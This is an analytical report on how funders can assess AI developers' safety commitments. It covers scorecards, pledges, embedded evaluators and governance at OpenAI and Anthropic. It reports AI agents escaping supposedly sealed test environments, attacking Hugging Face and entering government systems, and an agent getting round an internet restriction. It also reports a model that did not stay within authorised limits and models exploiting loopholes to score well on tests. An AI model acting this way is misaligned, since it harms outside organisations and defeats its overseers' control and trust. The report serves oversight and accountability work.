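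The formula that measures the worth of an endorsement also works here. Suppose a funder thinks a developer has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. If 95% of trustworthy developers and 90% of untrustworthy ones would publish a safety policy, publication raises the funder's confidence to only 51%. Suppose instead that the developer finds a serious flaw in a finished model, nobody outside knows about it, and 60% of trustworthy developers but only 10% of untrustworthy ones would hold the model back. Holding it back raises the funder's confidence from 50% to 86%, and releasing it lowers that confidence to 31%.

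Some promises require no sacrifice because they depend on a condition that nobody expects to be met. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. But each would stop only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. A company in the lead might even gain from a general slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace.

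### What the scorecards count

The first large set of promises dates from 2023, when 15 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House. Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

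The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did best where a promise was easy to keep. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and so could not have broken the promise.

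The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which they score at 0% in their text and 100% in their table. On either figure, most of the companies had published no evidence that their models would be hard to steal.

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, from rewards for reporting flaws to plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows some of the results alongside the White House scores.

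| Company | White House commitments | Index, overall | Index, information sharing | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google (Index: Google DeepMind) | 77% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D | F |
| xAI | did not sign | F | D | F |
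| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | F | D- | F |

Every company scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers a company's strategy and research for keeping control of very powerful systems. Existential safety matters most to a funder worried about superintelligence, and no company got above a D+ on it.

Both scorecards mostly measure disclosure. Most of the White House commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, so a company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero. The Index also draws on news reports and safety tests, but the Future of Life Institute can't check what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". Neither scorecard can show how much the promises changed what companies did. The institute also advocates prohibiting superintelligence until scientists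 agree that it can be controlled, and one of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that demand.

Developers can also get good grades for safety work that later fails. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran the broadest set of tests and worked with a wide range of outside testers. That grade was based on evidence up to early June. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out during one of the company's own tests and attacked another company.

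Some evaluators measure how models behave instead of what companies publish. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker covering 17 tests (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). One test counts how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two other Google models came first on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document. The ranking depends on the test, and a good result may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about behaviour outside the settings they cover.

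### Anthropic drops a pledge and delays a model

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, was to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

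The argument may well be right, and it closely resembles the case for founding Anthropic. But the company had rivals in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the objection when it made the pledge. By 2026 its models were far more powerful and the pledge had become much harder to keep. The reviewers for the Index accused the industry of changing its own standards and urged Anthropic to restore the commitment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

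Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge before the pledge required it to stop, but this is weak evidence about its motives. A developer that had honestly changed its mind would do the same, and so would a cynical one that expected to reach the threshold soon, because withdrawing a promise early looks better than breaking it later. The withdrawal does show that Anthropic could drop the pledge without asking anyone who had invested before 2026 because of it.

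Anthropic has lost business by keeping some of its other promises. According to the Index, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic meant those two limits, but weaker evidence that it can enforce them. When interviewers later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

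Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that no accident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

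The delay looks much more like a costly signal than the policy did. A developer that cared only about winning probably wouldn't give up six weeks unless it had an accident to explain away. It might, though, if it was short of computing power or wasn't ready to start, and outsiders have never seen the original schedule. Amodei also asked Congress for new rules in the same essay, and a voluntary delay made him more persuasive. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, so it couldn't affect the price the company received for them.

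The delay has not obviously slowed anyone else. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Google released two more models in November. Amodei's theory is that good behaviour spreads because people who choose to work for Anthropic tell the companies they turned down why they did so. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. A funder could ask for a dated list of these sacrifices, with an estimate of the revenue or lead given up each time.

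### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after accidents. In July a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be a closed environment. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI explains that it then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

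On 20 September another agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

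Almost any company would have paused training in these circumstances, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and a second attack could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of training. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, but they reveal something about its judgement. In August, OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to restart its largest run, but it had to stop an affected run about three weeks later. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, notes that staff chose how quickly to resume work with the same models after only partial repairs. It argues that the company had made commitments to state attorneys general about exactly this kind of decision.

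OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. The company had planned to release the model in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved it because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This comes close to the invented case of a flaw that only the developer can see, and OpenAI gave up a flagship release. But OpenAI was already under investigation, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a purely selfish company might have made the same choice. A funder should raise its opinion of OpenAI a little, but much less than in the invented case.

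The sacrifice was also short, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by 19 November. Astra may have been a real improvement, since it did best on Gray Swan's test for exploiting loopholes. But the outside assessors OpenAI had named three days earlier could not have finished checking whether the fault was gone.

### Who hears about an accident, and when

A developer's honesty is easiest to judge when only the developer knows that something has gone wrong. The attack on Hugging Face didn't test OpenAI in this way, because the victim announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's disclosure on 4 August that its models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests by two outside partners (OpenAI, 2026) only partly met this condition, because the partners had found the problem and could have reported it themselves.

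OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal, but did not tell the government until 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. A careful company might need a few days to confirm what had happened, but the owner of a computer system needs to look for damage at once, and a provisional warning takes very little effort. A slow internal process or a wish to protect OpenAI's reputation could explain the delay equally well, and neither would reassure a funder.

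On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that went back to April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was investigating.

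The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because a dishonest developer would have been tempted to keep quiet if the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. But disclosing was easier than it would have been a month earlier, because a rival's larger accident was already in the news. Given the dates, a funder should also ask whether Anthropic took about three months to notice what its models had done, which would be a failure of monitoring, or knew sooner and waited, which would be a failure of candour.

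Counting disclosed accidents would be a poor way to rank developers, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If much of that list came from OpenAI's own reports, other companies may conclude that it is safer not to look. A legal duty to report would weaken that incentive, because companies would then face a penalty for staying silent too. The American government has only started to create such a duty. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that in October the government's new task force on superintelligence told an official to set up ways of reporting incidents.

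### Inspectors inside the company

Funders would have to infer less from a developer's public behaviour if outsiders could see what happens inside it. For one month early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so that it could assess the danger from agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That month ended on 16 March. The intrusions by Anthropic's models began in April and the attack on Hugging Face came in July, so funders can't rely on a single inspection for very long.

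On 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to having embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. At the end of the month, the heads of six companies met at the White House and signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

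Under Anthropic's main arrangement, which began in October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in those narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

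OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out separate terms for each, along with rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; redactions in set categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | How the company builds and deploys its models | Anthropic pays for the work and is also a business partner |
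| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
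| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This falls short of what Altman had promised. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that none will check whether the company follows its safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm much of the article.

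Who chooses what an inspector sees can matter more than the inspector's skill. Suppose something went badly wrong in two of a company's ten large training runs. An inspector who picks one run at random has a 20% chance of picking a bad one, but if the company picks, the chance could be zero. OpenAI offered METR its largest run of the relevant kind. That is a sensible place to start and probably not the run OpenAI would choose if it wanted to hide something, but METR had asked for a broad survey.

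An evaluator's right to describe what it was not allowed to see partly makes up for limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Funders should read that part of the report first, since a company with little to hide will rarely refuse.

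Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. METR and Redwood Research had six days in total on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose analysis one of the investigators described as often wrong or overconfident. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar objection to Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Krell replies that large banks have teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people can't audit a frontier developer.

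### How independent the inspectors are

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient with it. Accenture, a large consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

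Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is a doubtful case for another reason. Its staff will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, which is useful but closer to a supplier's work than an auditor's. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

METR, Apollo and Transluce have a stronger claim to independence, but they need the companies' permission to do their most interesting work, and a company can decline to invite a harsh critic back. These groups fall somewhere between the friendly endorser and the independent reviewer described in the previous section. A law that gave inspectors a right of entry would make these groups more independent.

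Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute in January 2026 to set standards for such audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the institute's founding paper has 47 co-authors and defines four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A funder could use this scale to see that a six-week audit of selected documents is nearer the bottom than the top.

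By December 2026, Anthropic had carried out much of its September pledge, and OpenAI had begun a smaller version of it. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will last until about March 2027. Until the evaluators publish findings that a company would have preferred to keep private, funders must judge mainly by the terms of the evaluators' contracts.

### Employees who speak up, and the law

Employees see more than any inspector, and they can warn outsiders if they don't expect retaliation. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Companies must be able to punish real leaks, but a company with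 something to hide would give the same explanation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals have made the embedded assessments, which depend on frank conversations with staff, less useful.

People who give up money to speak out also signal that they are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity. The pledge is good evidence that he believes the warning, though the warning could still be wrong.

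Legal protection for staff who report dangers is still incomplete. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. An outside evaluator is in neither group, so the law would not clearly have protected the three researchers, whatever they had said.

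Illinois has gone further on inspection with a law that requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. A company subject to the law can then no longer end the audits when the findings become embarrassing. For 2027 at least, funders will have to rely largely on inspections that developers have agreed to. An investor negotiating a large round could make such an inspection a term of the deal and insist on seeing the full list of what the company withheld.

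Donors can pay for inspectors so that the inspectors don't depend on the companies for money, though they would still need the companies' consent. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI developers inspect one another. Rival developers would have the expertise to inspect each other and a motive to find fault, but they would also be looking for each other's trade secrets and might agree to overlook the faults they share.

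## What conditions attached to money have achieved

Inspectors can tell a funder what a developer is doing, but they can't make the developer stop. Funders who want that power usually seek it in return for money, through a board seat or terms attached to the payment. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which a foundation, a billionaire, a technology company and two state governments have all tried to steer. A lawsuit made much of the private correspondence public.

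### A board seat for $30 million

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it chose, and having Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, for study of the policy problems AI might cause, and for good basic research.

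Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good, but wrote that its case for the grant depended on the partnership. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers, and it thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It thought that safety researchers could do better work at such an organisation, and that the rest of the field would take safety more seriously. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had disagreed at first, because OpenAI wanted to distribute AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret.

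Karnofsky also had close personal ties to the applicant, OpenAI. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher there, and he shared a house with Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked for OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions. The foundation relied largely on its technical advisers for the view that OpenAI was one of the two leading organisations of its kind. It did not say which advisers it meant, but its usual ones included Dario Amodei and Christiano. OpenAI's staff also read the foundation's public explanation before it was published.

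Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, so readers could discount its enthusiasm, but disclosure doesn't improve the decision. The foundation did talk to other AI laboratories and safety groups before making the grant. It could also have asked someone with no ties to OpenAI to write the case against the grant, and published it.

### Hoffman's objection and Karnofsky's defence

In 2017 an outsider, the writer Ben Hoffman, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm however its research turned out. If the research led towards superintelligence, OpenAI would turn DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race and, by publishing its results, help less careful groups to join. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money, recruits and attention away from people working directly on alignment. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent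 grants to MIRI and three other AI safety groups combined, and it would take up much of the time Karnofsky had for the subject.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, so the race had never been between two teams. Another thought that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had done far more to start a race by alarming governments in Asia. A third expected that engineers, who had not listened to MIRI, would listen to safety arguments from a group that did excellent research.

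Hoffman gave too little weight to the influence Open Philanthropy thought it was buying. A director with real influence might reduce the risk from OpenAI by more than the grant increased it by speeding up OpenAI's work. He was more accurate about the race. OpenAI did become the rival that made Google hurry, though that took nearly six years and a lot of Microsoft's money.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it was probably more interested in the dangers than whichever company would have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because it had given Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions at a crucial time.

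OpenAI has said that its nonprofit received a total of about $130.5 million in donations, so the grant made up about 23% of them. But the foundation's endorsement may have mattered more than its money. One defender of the grant guessed that people who joined OpenAI out of concern about AI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. If they brought it forward by one year, and the endorsement was responsible for a twentieth of that, the endorsement brought powerful AI forward by about 18 days. For the grant to have been worthwhile, the board seat would have had to do enough good to outweigh that.

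Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally each year and in more depth after three years. When considering renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. The foundation did not renew the grant, and in November 2025 its page on the grant still had no answer to either question.

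The deeper review, due in 2020, would probably have been awkward to write. Around the end of that year, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021. Anyone at the foundation who wrote the review would have been judging their boss's work on the board of a company that his wife had left and now competed with. A funder with ties like these should commission an outside review when it makes the grant.

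### What the board's control was worth

OpenAI changed substantially while Karnofsky was a director. In March 2019 it announced a profit-making subsidiary. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. OpenAI told the public that it would cap investors' returns. It set the cap above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only once investors had reached it. Outsiders don't know whether Karnofsky thought the change was right or could not prevent it.

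That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, a hundred times one of Open Philanthropy's yearly payments. It became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing and gained rights to as much as $20 billion of profit. It added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In 2018 Kevin Scott, a Microsoft executive, had wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had given money to bring researchers together so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit business on the researchers' work.

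The nonprofit's board still had formal control of everything, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them were about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Toner, lost their seats.

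The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but almost everything of value in OpenAI could leave without their permission. They also handled the dismissal badly, giving the staff no example of what Altman had done and warning Microsoft only minutes beforehand. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that investigated later found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. A board would probably find it harder to stop one that the staff believed in and owned shares in.

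The board had also lacked information. Toner later said that she and other directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A funder who wants a board seat for safety reasons should ask for a written right to be told about new models before their release, so that its director can object in time.

### Conditions set by two attorneys general

In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to change OpenAI's structure, which would, among other things, take formal control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI publicly proposed something similar in 2024. State law makes the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, responsible for protecting charities' assets. After they pressed OpenAI, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as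 profit.

Both offices dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
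- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the same information.

The California Attorney General (2025) added monitoring terms in a signed memorandum. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and must pay for experts the attorney general hires to examine the proposed change. Senior staff must be available for a quarterly meeting. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

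These terms are far more precise than anything a donor is known to have obtained from OpenAI, but they have gaps. The notice period gives California time to go to court but no veto, and the nonprofit's board may still choose to give up its controlling shares. All but two of the nonprofit's directors can also sit on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. That is slightly unfair, because the board did try to use its power in 2023. But it was defeated because employees threatened to leave, and the conditions don't prevent them from doing so again.

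An attorney general, unlike a defeated board, doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. California's November 2026 lawsuit suggests the office that negotiated the terms is willing to go to court. A funder could ask OpenAI how many releases the safety committee has reviewed, delayed and stopped.

Neither state paid OpenAI for these promises. OpenAI made them because it wanted to complete a transaction that the states could have fought in court. It also needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft gave up its place as exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of its computing services, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of verified general AI, whichever comes first. Microsoft had written its conditions into contracts and still supplied something OpenAI couldn't easily replace, whereas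 OpenAI had no further reason to listen to Open Philanthropy after receiving its last payment.

### What a donor can enforce in court

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor can do anything once the money has gone. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In September 2017, when the other founders were considering a profit-making arm, he stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million and told them he would give nothing more until they committed to staying a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in his private notes that if they changed the structure three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. Withholding money had got him assurances, but OpenAI did eventually change its structure, and by then it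 had found a much richer backer.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to block the restructuring if the gifts had created such a trust.

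Her ruling of January 2026 matters more to other donors. She held that someone who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, even if they gave through a donor-advised fund, as Musk had and as Karnofsky had suggested to the Singularity Institute's donors in 2012. She also said, in a passage FindLaw reproduces, that a gift for a specific purpose such as medical research creates a trust, but a gift for an organisation's "general purposes" does not. Musk said he gave on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI denied this, and the judge sent the question to trial.

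The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's (2026) description of the verdict form, so it did not rule on the merits of his claims. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that, for his first claim, the harm had to have occurred after August 2021. Musk announced an appeal. He had asked for more than $100 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and for the removal of Altman and Brockman, but he also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI accused him of suing to help it.

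The case therefore did not establish whether OpenAI broke a promise, but it showed how hard it is for a donor to know when to sue. OpenAI changed in steps, each of which a patient donor might have tolerated, and Musk argued that he couldn't have understood the whole change until 2023. A donor can avoid this problem by specifying in the gift agreement which steps would break it, such as moving the charity's staff or inventions into a company.

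Open Philanthropy made its grant as "general support". Unless its agreement with OpenAI contained further terms, a court applying this ruling would probably find nothing to enforce. OpenAI had originally asked for money for a specific purpose, safety research. The foundation chose to ask for a board seat and leave OpenAI free to spend the money, which gave it influence instead of a legal claim. It had lost that influence by the end of 2023.

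### Investing in Anthropic to influence it

The founders of Anthropic had watched a nonprofit come to depend on one commercial investor, and they looked for sympathetic investors first. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. The following year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also said he wanted to reduce the danger from AI.

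Tallinn has described his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. The richer he is, the more he can give away. The world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth most. Some philanthropists call this last idea mission hedging, because the investor holds an asset that gains value as the problem gets worse.

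Wei Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky used in 2012, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought raised the risk of extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Another critic asked Tallinn to publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of applying there would hear them. Tallinn accepted that the criticism of investing was fair and said the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate. But a world in which he had refused did not seem obviously better to him.

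Tallinn's first reason is plausible, but if others would have invested in his place, he deserves less credit as well as less blame, as with Christiano's work on RLHF. The remaining benefits are the profit, which he can give away and an ordinary investor probably would not, and any influence he gained by investing early. Tallinn admits that the profit may arrive too late, because he could not easily sell shares in a private company and AI might advance faster than he could spend the money. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 should ease that problem once its early investors are free to sell.

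Tallinn's critics also make a point about bias, which is harder to answer. His money supports many of the groups that criticise and evaluate AI developers, and his wealth depends partly on one of those developers, Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he tells grantees to go easy on Anthropic, but a grantee who depends on him might hold back anyway. An investor in this position could transfer the shares to a charity that other people control, or let people with no stake in AI companies decide on grants that affect those companies.

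### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that they would not have to rely on their investors' good intentions alone. The trust, which the company described in 2023, is a small group of trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow in steps, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, until it reached a majority of the board. They chose their first director in 2024.

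The Trust improves on OpenAI's 2023 structure in one respect, because its trustees sit outside the company and have a single clear task. But they don't run the company. They can choose a director who cares about safety, and that director may still be outvoted or decide that the company needs to move faster. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the board was to consult the Trust about changes. In February 2026 the company still withdrew its pledge to pause, though the trustees may well have agreed to this.

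Anthropic says a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. The company did not give the percentages in 2023, although they determine how much protection the Trust offers. An investor who cares about safety should find them out, along with who holds the votes.

Early investors may be able to defend such an arrangement at first. In an invented example, a change needs 75% of the votes and the first funders hold 30%, so they can block it. If each new round of investment brings in voting shares equal to 15% of the enlarged total, the first funders' share falls to 25.5% after one round and 21.7% after two, which is too little to block the change. After six rounds it is 11.3%. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round, more than 100 times as much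 as in its first.

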